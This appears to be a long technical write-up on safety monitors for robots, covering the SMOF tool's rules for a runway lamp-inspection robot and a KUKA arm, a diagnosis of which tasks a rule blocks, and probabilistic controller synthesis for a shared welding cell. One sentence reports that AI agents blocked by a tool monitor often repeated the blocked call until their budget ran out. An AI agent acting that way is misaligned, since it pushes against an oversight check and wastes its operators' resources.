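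Masson defends the irreversible stop by arguing that a controller that brings the robot so close to a prohibited zone has probably malfunctioned, and that a robot with a faulty controller should not keep driving. This is persuasive if the robot's normal route stays outside the margin. If the robot had to follow a row of lamps inside the margin, a working controller would also trigger the stop, and the robot would need rescuing on an ordinary mission.

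Masson reports no such difficulty with the communication rule, although it uses the same full stop. The likely reason is that a radio link can recover while the robot stands still. A stop strands the robot when the condition that triggered it can clear only if the robot moves, as with the distance to a zone.

The safety proof also depends on how the model links speed and distance. Masson's printed constraint holds the distance fixed only if the robot is stationary both before and after a step. As written, it would let the robot cross the boundary in the step in which it comes to a halt, which would make the rule unsafe. Masson's results show the distance frozen in that step too. This amounts to assuming that the threshold is far enough from the zone for the robot to stop in time.

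### Working in warning states

The collision invariant was the hardest of the four, and the researchers began with a simplified model with one obstacle. They assumed that the robot is not responsible for rear-end collisions, much as with cars, so the monitor checks only the front and sides. The robot steers with all four wheels and can turn on the spot, so it could swing into something behind it. Two further invariants, on driving direction and on how sharply the robot may turn, address this risk.

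The model places the obstacle on a grid around the robot, with six classes from left to right and three from front to back. It also records whether the robot is moving. A collision counts as catastrophic only if the robot is moving, because the operator must be able to walk up to a parked robot and touch it.

The full stop works if the obstacle was previously far away to the left, to the right or ahead. Sterela calculated how far away it has to be for the robot to halt before meeting it. An operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway during measurements, so the fastest obstacle to consider is a pedestrian at about 5 kilometres per hour.

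With only the full stop available, the robot can stay safe by stopping whenever anything comes near. But its job requires it to pass close to lamps. It would stop at the first lamp and never start again, because the lamp would not move away. An automatic diagnosis of this rule later confirmed that the robot could never drive with a lamp under its sensor.

Masson notes that this was the first SMOF case in which warning states were also working states. Usually a robot has no reason to stay in a warning state. For instance, a robot that drifts towards its speed limit loses nothing when the monitor brakes it to a safe speed. The runway robot, however, has to stay in a warning state while it moves beside a lamp, and the monitor prevents only the last step into a collision.

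By default, SMOF requires that the robot can reach every non-catastrophic state, which is often too strict. Requiring only that it can reach the safe states would do no harm for the speed limit, but it would fail for the collision invariant. The robot does its entire task in the warning states, which this weaker requirement leaves out, so the rule that stops the robot at every lamp would be accepted.

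### A new sensor and a limit on turning

The monitor must distinguish lamps from people to let lamps come close while keeping people away. The robot originally had two laser scanners low on the platform. Each scanned an arc of more than 180 degrees, but neither could measure an obstacle's height. A lamp at most 20 centimetres high, which passes under the sensor support, therefore looked the same as a person's legs. The monitor could ensure safety only by keeping everything away from the support, which made measurement impossible.

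The solution was a third laser scanner, mounted higher on the support. If a scanner on the platform detects something that the scanner on the support does not, the obstacle is low. The monitor can make this comparison only on the robot's right, where the support is. Anywhere else, it treats an obstacle as potentially tall and mobile.

Even when the robot recognised the lamp, passing it was still unsafe because the platform could turn into it. The full stop would not help because it would end the measurement. The researchers therefore needed an intervention that blocks the step into the lamp but allows the step alongside it.

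The chosen intervention restricts right turns. In the model, this prevents a low obstacle on the right from moving one class closer to the platform. The robot can still steer left, and it can still drive forwards, so the lamp passes under the sensor from front to back. The restriction works only because lamps don't move. If a low obstacle could move towards the robot, limiting steering would not prevent the collision.

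Finding this intervention took several rounds of discussion. It had to prevent the collision in the model, and Sterela's engineers had to be able to build it to a high level of reliability. *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* (2017), an earlier paper on the robot, presents the case partly as an illustration of how safety affects the development of an autonomous system. Here, the robot needed one more sensor and one more means of intervention to do its job under supervision.

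With the two interventions, SMOF found a single safe and permissive strategy. Its output was a list of 16 warning states, each defined by four values, followed by the interventions for each state. Simplified by hand, the list came down to two rules:

- If a high obstacle is close, trigger the full stop, whether or not the robot is moving.
- If a low obstacle is in the sensor's zone, restrict right turns.

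Under these rules, the monitor intervenes continuously while the robot measures lights and is therefore active for most of a successful mission. But it prevents a turn that the robot should not make anyway, so counting interventions would be a poor way to judge how much the monitor obstructs the robot.

### When the search could not finish

A single point on a grid represents a runway poorly, because a wall or a large object can extend across several classes at once, and the robot may meet a person and a lamp at the same time. The researchers built a more realistic model with five zones around and under the robot, any number of which can be occupied at once.

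On the grid, an obstacle's position changes by one class at a time, so the obstacle has to come near before it can hit anything. Zones have no such order, so the researchers had to write constraints stating that nothing can touch the platform if the platform and the zones next to it were empty a step earlier. They also had to add memory variables so that lamps would not appear or vanish beside a stationary robot. Masson describes this part of the modelling as very arduous.

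The number of warning states rose from 16 to 94 because any non-catastrophic state with something near the robot is a warning state. The zone and speed classes give 144 combinations, of which 48 are catastrophic. Only two are safe, those where every zone is empty and the robot is either moving or stationary. The remaining 94 are warning states.

This was too much for SMOF's search. With two interventions, the number of complete strategies grows as follows:

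| Model | Warning states | Complete strategies | Outcome of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle on a grid | 16 | 2³², about 4.3 billion | One strategy found |
| Five zones | 94 | 2¹⁸⁸, about 4 × 10⁵⁶ | No strategy found |

Cutting branches lets the tool skip most candidates, which was enough for the grid model. For the zone model, the search variant that can prove no solution exists did not finish in a realistic time. A faster variant, which discards branches more aggressively, ended after four minutes without finding a solution.

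The fast variant's empty result was wrong, because a solution exists. Masson explains that this variant prunes too much when an intervention has a precondition about the recent past, as the full stop does. Such an intervention probably looks useless until other rules control how the robot arrives in a state, and by then the search has dropped it. An engineer who believed the empty result might have paid for another actuator or given up part of the task unnecessarily.

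The researchers then wrote the rules themselves, carrying over what they had learned from the grid model:

| Zone | What the monitor detects | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| In front and to the left | Any obstacle | Full stop |
| Front right | A high obstacle | Full stop |
| Front right | Low obstacles only | Restrict right turns |
| Right side of the robot | A high obstacle | Full stop |
| Beside the platform, under the sensor | A high obstacle | Full stop |
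| Beside the platform, under the sensor | Low obstacles only | Restrict right turns |
| The platform itself | Physical contact | Full stop |

NuSMV confirmed that this strategy is safe and universally permissive. Masson calls the failure of the search *state explosion*, the usual name for the rapid growth of a model as observations are added. Here the model stayed small enough to check, but there were too many possible strategies to search. Verifying a proposed strategy is far easier than finding one, so engineers can still use the checker where the automatic search fails, if someone can guess a good strategy. The simplified model was useful mainly because it supplied that guess.

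The full stop and the restriction on turning can now be active at once, for example if a person stands ahead on the left while a lamp is ahead on the right. The restriction is needed even during a full stop because the lamp may be nearer than the braking distance, and the platform could otherwise veer into it while slowing down.

"Universally permissive" here means that the robot can always resume work if whatever stopped it can leave. The model lets high obstacles come and go, so after a full stop the checker can always find a future in which the obstacle leaves and the robot drives on. This is reasonable for pedestrians, but a tall object that stays put would strand the robot, just as the prohibited zone does. A lamp on the left could also strand it, because the monitor cannot recognise the lamp as low there and treats it as an obstacle that might leave. Allowing fixed obstacles to leave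 only adds transitions to the model, so the safety proof still holds.

### Checking all the rules together

SMOF models each invariant separately, so it can miss interactions between the rules for different invariants. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when the vehicle ahead is too close and accelerate when the vehicle behind is too close. Each rule is sensible alone, but in dense traffic they require opposite actions.

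To look for such conflicts, the researchers combined the models for the four invariants into one. Some of them use the same observation with different classes. The speed-limit model has three classes of speed, while the collision model only distinguishes stationary from moving. If the two varied independently, the combined model could contain a robot that is stationary and speeding at the same time. The researchers prevented this with a shared variable that has four classes:

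| Shared speed class | In the speed-limit model | In the collision model |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Below the margin | Stationary |
| Moving, below the margin | Below the margin | Moving |
| Within the margin | Within the margin | Moving |
| At or above the limit | Catastrophic | Moving |

Interventions need the same treatment, because a full stop triggered by the communication rule also stops the robot in the models for the collision and prohibited-zone rules. The combined model therefore has one signal for each intervention, which is on whenever any strategy requests it. The intervention then takes effect in every model that includes it, as long as that model's preconditions are met.

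The checker easily detects crude conflicts, such as two interventions that raise and lower the same variable. It cannot detect a conflict that depends on physical details missing from the models. For this reason, the user has to list the pairs of interventions that must never be active together. For each forbidden pair i and j, the checker tests

**AG ¬(i ∧ j)**

which means that i and j are never both active. The test is only as good as the list, so a conflict that nobody thought of will pass.

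Permissiveness also has to be tested again after strategies are merged, even if each strategy passed by itself. Two strategies may each leave open a different way to reach the same state, but together they can block both. Sterela's collision strategy is universally permissive in its own model, which contains no prohibited zones, so the robot can always return to measuring lamps. In the combined system, the robot may stray towards a prohibited zone, where the full stop then holds it, so it can no longer always resume measuring.

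The analysis found no conflicts between the four strategies. LAAS-CNRS has published it for download with seven of the models, so other engineers can rerun the checks or change the assumptions.

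## Finding which rule blocks which task

When SMOF finds no strategy that is both safe and permissive, it reports only that none exists. The engineer can drop the permissiveness requirements and get a safe strategy, but then has no list of what the robot can no longer do. SMOF's report is the same whether braking alone keeps the KUKA robot out of one state it may never need or stopping near every obstacle keeps the runway robot from measuring any lights. Masson developed a diagnosis that distinguishes these cases, and a way to specify which states the robot's work depends on.

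Unexplained refusals also cause problems while a system is running. *MENTOR* (2026), which proposes a monitor for AI agents that call software tools, found that when the monitor blocked a call without giving guidance, agents often repeated the call until their budget ran out.

### Deficiencies and impacts

The diagnosis takes a safe strategy that is not permissive and produces two results:

- The *permissiveness deficiencies* of the strategy are the required states that fail the permissiveness check. If a state fails EF s, the robot can never reach it. If it passes EF s but fails AG EF s, the robot can reach it at first but may lose it after an intervention.
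- The *permissiveness impact* of an intervention in a warning state is the set of states that the robot can no longer reach once that intervention is active there.

The algorithm calls NuSMV many times, each time with one small question:

1. For each required state s, test EF s. Record every failure.
2. For each state that passed, test AG EF s. Record every failure.
3. For each recorded state s, and for each warning state w with an intervention i that the strategy applies there, test the formula below. If it fails, add s to the impact of i in w.

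**EF (w ∧ i) → EF (w ∧ i ∧ EX EF s)**

EX means "in at least one next state". The formula means that if the robot can get into w with i active, it can do so and still have a path to s after the next step. If the strategy applies several interventions in w, the algorithm tests each one alone and then every combination.

The formula needs EX because EF counts every state as reachable from itself in zero steps. For example, the runway robot may be driving close to a prohibited zone when the monitor triggers the full stop. The robot is still in the state "close and moving" at that moment, so EF alone would hold for that state. One step later the robot is stationary and can never return to that state. With EX, the formula fails, and the diagnosis records that the state has become unreachable.

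### Output that an engineer can read

A list of individual states is little help in a large model. For the runway robot's five-zone model, SMOF printed a brake-only strategy as a rule naming 82 numbered warning states, which the engineer had to look up in a list of 94. Masson passes such formulas to Z3, a solver that checks whether any combination of values makes a logical formula true. One of Z3's simplification procedures tests each part of a formula and, if that part can never be true, replaces it with "false". The procedure can be slow and may need several runs, but it reduced the 82 state numbers to seven short conditions on the robot's observations.

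The tool also groups the results of the diagnosis. It first merges all the warning states and interventions that have the same impact into one "from" condition. It then merges all the lost states that share a "from" condition into one "to" condition, and Z3 shortens both conditions. For the prohibited zone, two warning states each lose their paths to the same three states. The tool prints these six missing connections as a single missing path from "close to the zone with the full stop active" to "far from the zone, or close and moving".

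### One harmless loss and one fatal one

For the KUKA robot with only a brake, the tool again reports one missing path, from `s = 1 & brake` to `s = 2 & a = 0`, where s is the speed class and a is the arm position. Once the monitor brakes within the speed margin, the robot cannot reach high speed with its arm folded. The strategy has no other deficiency, and Masson considers high speed with a folded arm useless for a robot that carries objects around a factory, so the strategy could be acceptable as it stands.

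The condition `s = 1` covers two warning states, one with the arm folded and one with it extended, but only braking with the arm folded causes the loss. We can see this from the strategy that combines the brake with the arm block, which also brakes in the margin when the arm is extended but still lets the robot fold its arm and accelerate to high speed. The diagnosis lists both states because an impact includes everything the robot cannot reach from that point on under the whole strategy, even if a rule elsewhere causes the loss. The diagnosis therefore narrows the search, but the engineer still has to change the listed rules one at a time to find the one at fault.

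The runway robot's result is far worse. Masson used the five-zone model to diagnose the rule that brakes whenever anything is near the robot. The tool first reported that the robot can never reach `z4 = 0 & z5 = 2 & v = 1`, a condition that covers 12 combinations of values in the model. In these states, nothing is touching the platform, there are only low obstacles under the sensor, and the robot is moving, as it would be when measuring a lamp.

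The tool also found that 89 of the model's 96 non-catastrophic states are not universally reachable, and it summarised the missing paths in six groups. The first group starts with the robot stationary, the brake on, and a low obstacle at the front right or under the sensor. From there the robot cannot reach any state in which it moves while the platform and the sensor zone are clear. Those states and the unreachable measuring states include every state in which the robot moves without a collision, so a robot that has stopped beside a lamp never moves again. The other five groups describe zones beside the stationary robot that cannot gain or lose a lamp. This also happens because the robot stands still, so a single fault explains why all 89 states are not universally reachable.

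The number of lost states doesn't reliably show how serious a loss is. Masson accepts the full stop near a prohibited zone, even though it makes three of four non-catastrophic states unavailable after an intervention. A strategy that blocked only the 12 measuring states, however, would be useless to Sterela. To judge how serious a loss is, someone has to work out what the robot would be doing under each condition.

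Masson believes the diagnosis would have saved several rounds of modelling on the runway robot. This is plausible, since the output points to lamps and braking, but the researchers already knew the answer when they ran it. The method can also require many checks. With 89 deficient states and 94 warning states, step 3 can take more than 8,000 for a single intervention. If SMOF returns many safe but non-permissive strategies, the engineer must choose which to diagnose without guidance on which would be easiest to improve.

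### Requiring tasks instead of states

If a loss is harmless, the requirement that flagged it was too strict. LAAS-CNRS reports that when SMOF finds no solution, the cause is often the default requirement that every non-catastrophic state remain reachable. The alternative is *task-based permissiveness*, which Masson calls custom permissiveness. The engineer lists the robot's functions and requires only that the states those functions need remain reachable.

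For the arm hazard, the specifications suggest that the robot must be able to perform four functions: drive at a minimum cruise speed, stop or drive slowly, extend its arm, and fold it. The engineer describes these functions in a separate model with its own classes. The safety model divides speed at the margin and the limit, while the function model divides it only at the cruise speed.

Masson binds the two models with a shared speed variable, as in the runway robot's combined model:

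| Shared speed class | In the safety model | In the function model |
|---|---|---|
| Below cruise speed | Low | Slow motion |
| Cruise speed or more, below the margin | Low | Cruise motion |
| Within the margin | Margin | Cruise motion |
| At or above the limit | High | Cruise motion |

If the models use different quantities that depend on each other, the engineer instead adds a constraint, such as that speed cannot change while acceleration is zero.

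Each function becomes a condition *req* that describes a set of states, and the tool generates

**AG EF (req)**

From every state the robot can get to, it must be able to reach at least one state in the set. For example, cruise motion covers three of the four speed classes, so a strategy may block two of those three and still pass.

With these four requirements, SMOF returned the earlier strategy and a new one that uses only the brake. Masson notes that braking alone may be preferable in some cases, because the monitor then never interferes with the arm. Braking alone also saves KUKA the cost of making an arm block reliable.

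This result depends on the cruise speed. In the table, a robot can cruise at a speed in the safety model's low class. If KUKA's cruise speed were above the limit for an extended arm, the robot could cruise only at high speed, and the brake-only strategy would fail.

Separate requirements can also miss combinations. All four formulas would hold for a robot that could cruise only with its arm extended, since each formula concerns either speed or the arm. If the robot has to carry boxes at cruise speed with its arm folded, the engineer must list that combination as a separate function.

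Masson tried the approach on three hazards:

| Hazard | Functions required | Default requirement | Task-based requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm extended at speed | Slow motion, cruise motion, arm folding, arm extension | One strategy, with brake and arm block | The same strategy and a brake-only one |
| Gripped box tilted too far | Carrying a box at a low angle | Safe strategy, but none that is also permissive | A strategy that stops the arm's rotation and locks the gripper |
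| Entering a prohibited zone | Moving, stopping | No strategy | No strategy until Masson weakened "moving" |

The gripper result shows how much the default requirement depends on how an engineer models the robot. A simpler model with the same two interventions had a strategy that met this requirement. The gripper model also includes the distance between the fingers, which adds states that must all remain reachable, and no strategy met the requirement. The task-based requirement is only that the robot can carry a box at a low angle, so the extra detail does not make it harder to meet.

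### Weakening one function at a time

Some functions conflict with safety even after the engineer has removed every unnecessary state. Masson offers three ways to ask for less:

- **Enlarge the set of acceptable states.** "Move at cruise speed" might become "move, even slowly". The engineer has to redraw the speed classes and bind the two models again.
- **Replace AG EF (req) with EF (req).** The function must be available at the start, but an intervention may end it for good.
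- **Remove the function.** If SMOF then finds a strategy, the function was incompatible with the required safety, and the designers can revise the robot or its operating rules.

The engineer chooses full strength, EF or removal by writing 0, 1 or 2 beside the function's name in a configuration file. The other functions keep their full requirements.

The prohibited-zone case needed this step. The engineer had required only that the robot could always move and always stop, but SMOF found no rules that met those requirements. The diagnosis, which works on functions as well as single states, reported no path from "close to the zone with the full stop active" to "move". No other intervention was available, so Masson weakened "move" to EF and left "stop" unchanged. SMOF then returned the expected rule, which applies the full stop near the zone.

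Simple permissiveness had already produced the same rule, but the configuration file now records that, under this rule, the monitor may permanently stop the robot from moving.

### Suggesting a missing intervention

A lost function may be too important to give up, as measuring lamps was for the runway robot. For such cases, Masson proposed a procedure that generates candidate interventions from the model.

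It starts from an ideal intervention that removes only the step into a catastrophe. Suppose the KUKA robot is in the speed margin with its arm folded. The ideal intervention would let it accelerate as long as the arm stayed folded, and let the arm extend as long as the speed stayed below the limit. It would prevent only the two changes together. Masson calls such interventions "magical", because controlling two independent quantities this precisely is closer to a complex control function than to something a monitor can rely on. The procedure therefore splits them into simpler ones:

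1. For each warning state and each catastrophe one step away, take every observation separately and forbid it from having its catastrophic value in the next step. The arm model has three warning states and two observations, which gives six candidates.
2. Rewrite each candidate as a physical change. "The speed must not be high next" means "do not accelerate" for a robot in the margin, but "slow down" for one that is already above the limit.
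3. Merge candidates that have the same effect. Four remain for the arm: do not accelerate, slow down, do not extend the arm, and fold the arm.
4. Ask the engineer to delete duplicates and anything nobody can build, and to add preconditions such as the time a brake needs to take effect.

The candidate "do not accelerate" is the brake the robot already had. When Masson gave SMOF all four candidates, SMOF found one strategy, the original combination of the brake and the arm block. The procedure had derived the arm block from the model alone.

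For the gripped box, Masson assumed the monitor had no interventions. The procedure produced four candidates, and SMOF found eight safe and permissive strategies. After the engineer's review, two remained. One was the known solution, which combines the rotation stop with the gripper lock. The other also locks the gripper, but if a box approaches the maximum angle, it opens the gripper and drops the box. This satisfies the invariant because the robot is no longer holding a tilted box. Masson points out that it would conflict with an invariant against dropping boxes, but the conflict check can find this only if someone has written that invariant.

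Masson did not implement the procedure in the thesis, but worked through both examples by hand, and their answers were already known. In its summary, LAAS-CNRS lists the diagnosis as an addition to the tool, but describes suggesting interventions as something it has "studied". The procedure does not guarantee that its candidates will be sufficient, and Masson did not try it on the five-zone model, whose observations change in more complicated ways.

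It might still have helped with the lamps. In the simpler grid model, a lamp under the sensor is one class to the right of the platform. Steps 1 and 2 then give the candidate "the obstacle must not move one class closer to the platform", which is the effect of restricting right turns. Sterela's engineers would still have had to work out that steering could produce this effect and how to make it reliable.

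### Who decides what counts as a task

The engineer using the tool chooses the functions. Masson advises looking at the observations in a safety invariant and finding the functions in the robot's specifications that involve them. An invariant about the arm's position, for example, needs no function for driving the platform. Masson also suggests giving functions priorities, so that SMOF could drop the least important one first, but leaves open how to identify the right functions and rank them.

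HAZOP-UML provides a systematic way to identify hazards, but no comparable procedure exists for listing functions. As Masson suggests, the mission diagrams drawn for HAZOP-UML would be a sensible place to start, since they already contain steps such as following the line of lamps and returning to base.

Neither the check nor the diagnosis covers a function that is missing from the list. Suppose an engineer reused the functions from the prohibited-zone case for the collision hazard, with "move" weakened to EF and "stop" at full strength. The rule that brakes near every obstacle would pass, because the robot can move before it meets its first lamp and can always stop. The robot would never measure a light, but the check would miss this because nobody listed "move with a low obstacle under the sensor".

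An overly strict default requirement is easier to notice than a missing function, because SMOF returns no solution and the engineer has to investigate. When a function is missing, SMOF still returns a solution, so the work appears finished.

Proofs that a monitor intervenes as little as possible have a similar limit. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that its monitor for robots working alongside people always chooses the least restrictive action that its safety policy permits. If the policy permits only a stop, the proof still holds when the monitor stops the robot, whatever task that interrupts.

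Running the diagnosis with the default requirement first is a reasonable precaution, even when the engineer intends to use a task list. The diagnosis then shows every state that the strategy blocks, and someone who knows the robot's work can decide which losses to accept. For the KUKA arm, this would record that the brake-only design prevents the robot from driving fast with the arm folded. If the factory later wanted the robot to cross a long hall quickly, its engineers would know which rule to reconsider.

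## A welding cell shared by a robot and a person

Masson's diagnosis shows which tasks a rule blocks, but not how often it blocks them or how much work is lost. SMOF also assumes that the monitor's sensors never fail. Suppose a range finder misses one person in twenty. A model that includes this fault contains a path to an accident, so AG ¬cata fails for every controller that depends on the range finder, good or bad. To choose between these controllers, engineers need to know how likely an accident is under each one and how much work each one prevents.

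*Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) examines these questions in a welding cell at a British company. The operator places a workpiece on a workbench. A fixed robot arm carries it to a spot welder, holds it during welding and returns it to the bench. A range finder with a rotating laser beam scans the area around the welder and distinguishes two distances, near and close. A light barrier detects anyone reaching across the workbench.

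The safety analysis lists three accidents: the arm hits the operator hard, the arm touches the operator, or sparks burn the operator's skin. Four hazards can lead to them, and each has a requirement for making the cell safe and another for resuming work:

| Hazard | Required response | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | The robot makes a monitored stop | The operator has left the workbench |
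| Operator reaches onto the workbench while the robot is elsewhere | The robot limits its power and force if it brings a workpiece to the bench | The operator has left the workbench |
| Operator enters the safeguarded area while the robot or welder is active | The welder switches off, the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance, and a notice tells the operator to leave | The operator has left |
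| Operator is close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are working | The welder switches off and the robot makes a monitored stop | The operator has left and someone has reset the cell |

In a *monitored stop*, the robot keeps its power but does not move while a person is in the shared space. An *emergency stop* cuts the power, and someone has to reset the cell afterwards. Starting from these responses, the researchers modelled several alternatives for each hazard and used a program to compare them.

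### Choice and chance in one model

Their model is a *Markov decision process*. It has states and transitions like the models in the earlier cases, but each action available in a state has a probability for every state it may lead to. If the operator walks into the cell, for example, there is one probability that the range finder detects the operator and another that it does not. Some states offer several actions, such as an emergency stop and a monitored stop. A *policy* determines which action happens in each state. Once a policy is fixed, only the random outcomes are left undetermined, and the model becomes a *Markov chain*.

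PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes how likely events are in such models. To find the probability of an accident, it can assign the value 1 to every accident state and work backwards. The value of any other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If the model leaves a choice open, the checker takes the highest value for the worst case or the lowest for the best case. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the technique to work in the 1980s on algorithms that use random numbers. They report that it is now common in robotics, where it is often used to find a good controller as well as to check an existing one.

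Probabilistic temporal logic adds the operator P to the CTL formulas used so far. P>p [...] means that the event in brackets has a probability greater than p, where the engineer chooses p. The welding cell needs three kinds of property:

**P>p [G ¬accident]** (accident avoidance)

**AG (hazard → P>p [F mitigated])** (mitigation)

**AG (hazard → P>p [F finished])** (resumption)

With p set to 0.99, the first formula requires a probability above 99% that no accident ever happens. The second requires that whenever the controller has detected a hazard, it will probably make the cell safe. The third requires that the cell will then probably complete its production cycle without an accident. A controller that stopped the robot and never restarted it could satisfy the first two but would fail the third.

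Yes-or-no permissiveness is a special case of probabilistic permissiveness. In a Markov chain, EF s is the same as P>0 [F s], which holds even if the chance of reaching s is one in a million. Raising the probability threshold p rules out a controller under which a task is possible but almost never happens.

### Three assumed rates

The probabilities in the model include three important assumptions:

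- If the operator is close to the welding spot and the controller misses the hazard or reacts too late, an accident follows with a probability of 20%.
- The operator enters the cell in 10% of cases despite knowing that the robot and welder are active.
- The range finder fails to detect the operator in 5% of entries.

In a simplified calculation, on an occasion when the operator should stay out, the probability that they enter, the range finder misses them and an accident follows is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. Without a controller, every entry goes unhandled, so the probability is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The controller makes this accident 20 times less likely, provided it reacts in time whenever the range finder works. The full model has more hazards and more ways for them to develop, so its results differ from this calculation.

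### Getting back to work after a stop

An emergency stop near a prohibited zone could strand the runway robot permanently. The welding-cell controller has separate rules for ending an intervention. Suppose the range finder detects someone close to the welder during a weld, and the controller uses a monitored stop:

1. The controller puts the robot into the monitored stop and the welder into an idle state.
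2. It displays a notice telling the operator to leave.
3. It waits until the operator is outside the safeguarded area. Only then does the hazard count as mitigated.
4. It clears the notice and checks again that the hazard has gone.
5. It selects a less restrictive mode and restarts the work. Depending on the design, the robot continues the weld or exchanges the workpiece and starts over.

The wait in step 3 matters because a controller that restarted too early would detect the same hazard and stop again, and it could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

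Several hazards may be active at once, so ending one intervention must not cancel another. The researchers scored each switch between operating modes by how much it raises or lowers risk. When the controller responds to a hazard, it changes mode only if the score shows no increase in risk. A robot already in an emergency stop therefore stays there if a second hazard calls only for slower movement. When a hazard clears, the controller picks the most permissive mode the remaining hazards allow.

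A program called YAP generates most of these rules. The engineer describes the hazards, the possible responses and the conditions for resuming work, and YAP translates them into PRISM's modelling language. In *YAP*, Gleirscher (2020) explains that the engineer still has to build the model of the robot, welder and operator by hand, and know it well enough to connect the generated rules to it.

### Putting a price on blocking

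The researchers gave each response three scores. *Disruption* measures how much it disturbs production, *nuisance* how much it bothers the operator, and *effort* what it costs in wear, maintenance and energy. Higher scores are worse. For a person close to the welding spot, the options included:

| Response | Disruption | Nuisance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop with a visual warning | 9 | 5 × alarm intensity | 5.5 |
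| Monitored stop with a visual warning | 7.5 | 6 × alarm intensity | 6.5 |
| Emergency stop with a sound and a visual warning | 10 | 9 × alarm intensity | 5 |

With the same visual warning, the monitored stop disrupts production less than the emergency stop but scores slightly worse on nuisance and effort. The search for a controller divides productivity by the sum of disruption and effort. That sum is 14 for the monitored stop and 14.5 for the emergency stop, so raising the monitored stop's effort score from 6.5 to 7.1 would make its sum the larger one.

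Each controller is then judged on this productivity ratio, nuisance and risk. The engineers assigned risk points to actions, and the model adds an action's points to the total each time someone performs it during a hazard.

The researchers looked for *Pareto-optimal* controllers instead of combining the three quantities into one score. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. A program called EvoChecker searches for these controllers with a genetic algorithm. It generates many controllers with different responses and alarm intensities, uses a model checker to evaluate them, and forms new candidates from the best ones. The algorithm does not examine every candidate, so it may miss a better controller.

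The search found three useful groups of controllers, all with low nuisance. Four controllers had medium productivity and risk, two had the lowest risk but low productivity, and others had high productivity but high risk. The company would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Gleirscher and colleagues warn that EvoChecker relaxes the engineer's constraints if no controller satisfies them. It may then return a controller that breaks a safety limit, so the engineer must check the returned controller against the limits again. In the same situation, SMOF reports that no strategy exists.

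### How often accidents happen in the model

To measure safety, the researchers started the model in each hazardous state and computed the probability of reaching a safe state without an accident. For three of the hazards, the mean probability was 87% without a controller and 97% with one, so the mean accident probability fell from 13% to 3%, a reduction of 77%.

In the worst state, the probability of avoiding an accident was 63% with or without the controller. The mean also gives every hazardous state the same weight, however often the cell enters it. Each calculation starts with a hazard already present, so the remaining 3% is not the chance of an accident during a shift or production cycle.

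An earlier version of the method produced much less consistent results. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) presents seven models of the cell, each adding one hazard or accident to the previous one. PRISM searched each model for policies. The third model included burns from sparks but had no rule for a robot and operator sharing the workbench, and one of its policies had a mean accident probability of 71% in the hazardous states it could reach. After the researchers added this rule, the policies from all three searches avoided accidents with a probability of 100%. In the next model, which added the hazard of reaching onto the workbench, the most productive policy avoided accidents with a mean probability of only 71%.

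Those policies chose actions for the operator and the robot as well as for the safety controller, so a policy that maximised productivity could let work continue when the controller should have intervened. The best results came from a search that rewarded only the controller's actions, which in effect assumed that the controller acts faster than a person. In the 2022 version, the controller gets a turn after every physical action, and the operator chooses at random, with equal probability for each option. This removes the unrealistic competition for the next move, but real operators are unlikely to choose all options equally often.

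The seven models grew from 322 states to about 21,700, and PRISM took less than a minute for each search. Adding hazards multiplied the states less than it could have because the researchers excluded combinations they considered impossible or irrelevant. For instance, they assumed that one operator could not be at the workbench and the welding spot at the same time.

### What stopping costs

The researchers asked whether their controllers would cause fewer hard stops than a basic controller that switches the cell off at every intrusion. They compared productivity and risk to answer this, but did not report the number of stops. The table below gives their results, in the model's own units, for different responses to two hazards.

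| Operator and robot at the workbench | Operator in the safeguarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Emergency stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit power and force | Emergency stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Emergency stop | Limit power and force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Emergency stop | Adapt speed to distance | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit power and force | Limit power and force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit power and force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
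| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The cell produces 42% less with the basic controller in the first row than with no controller. With the most productive controller, it produces 39% more than with the basic one, and only 20% less than with no controller. Gleirscher and colleagues give this loss as 25%, but that is how much more the cell produces with no controller than with the most productive one. The most productive controller also lowers the cell's risk score by 77% compared with no controller.

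Most of the productivity gain adds little risk. Limiting power and force at the workbench, while keeping the emergency stop for the safeguarded area, raises productivity by 21% over the basic controller and adds 9 risk points. The controller in the third row produces only 3% more than that but adds another 40 points. If the scores are roughly right, the emergency stop at the workbench is the first to replace.

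The fourth row is not Pareto-optimal, because the fifth has higher productivity and lower risk. The risk of 0 in the first row is the sum of the engineers' points, so unlike a proof of AG ¬cata, it does not show that an accident is impossible.

The researchers also tried three responses to the hazard at the welding spot: an emergency stop, a monitored stop and letting the operator guide the robot by hand. All three gave the same productivity and risk, probably because the operator has to enter the safeguarded area first, and the controller has usually intervened before the operator gets close to the welder. The table therefore gives no evidence that a monitored stop at the welding spot saves work, even though its disruption score is lower.

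### Tests in a digital twin

Pandemic restrictions kept the researchers from using a replica of the cell in a University of Sheffield laboratory, so they ran the controller in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation that uses the same connections as the physical equipment. In each of 100 tests, the simulated operator reached across the workbench and then walked to the welder. The operator's waiting times at four points varied between tests, so the intrusions interrupted the robot and welder at different stages of their work.

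The controller detected and mitigated every hazard, and the cell always resumed work and finished its cycle. In separate measurements, the controller's slowest response took about 40 milliseconds to compute.

The researchers also simulated a case outside the model's assumptions, in which one operator reached across the workbench while another walked to the welder. The controller handled the first hazard but did not recognise the second, so the welder stayed on and the second operator received no warning. The researchers had assumed that nobody could be at the welding spot while someone was at the workbench. This assumption kept the model small but also removed this case from the controller.

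The 100 tests varied only the operator's waiting times, so they are evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that range finders miss 5% of entries or that people ignore the rules 10% of the time.

### A mobile robot that can stop, slow down or take a detour

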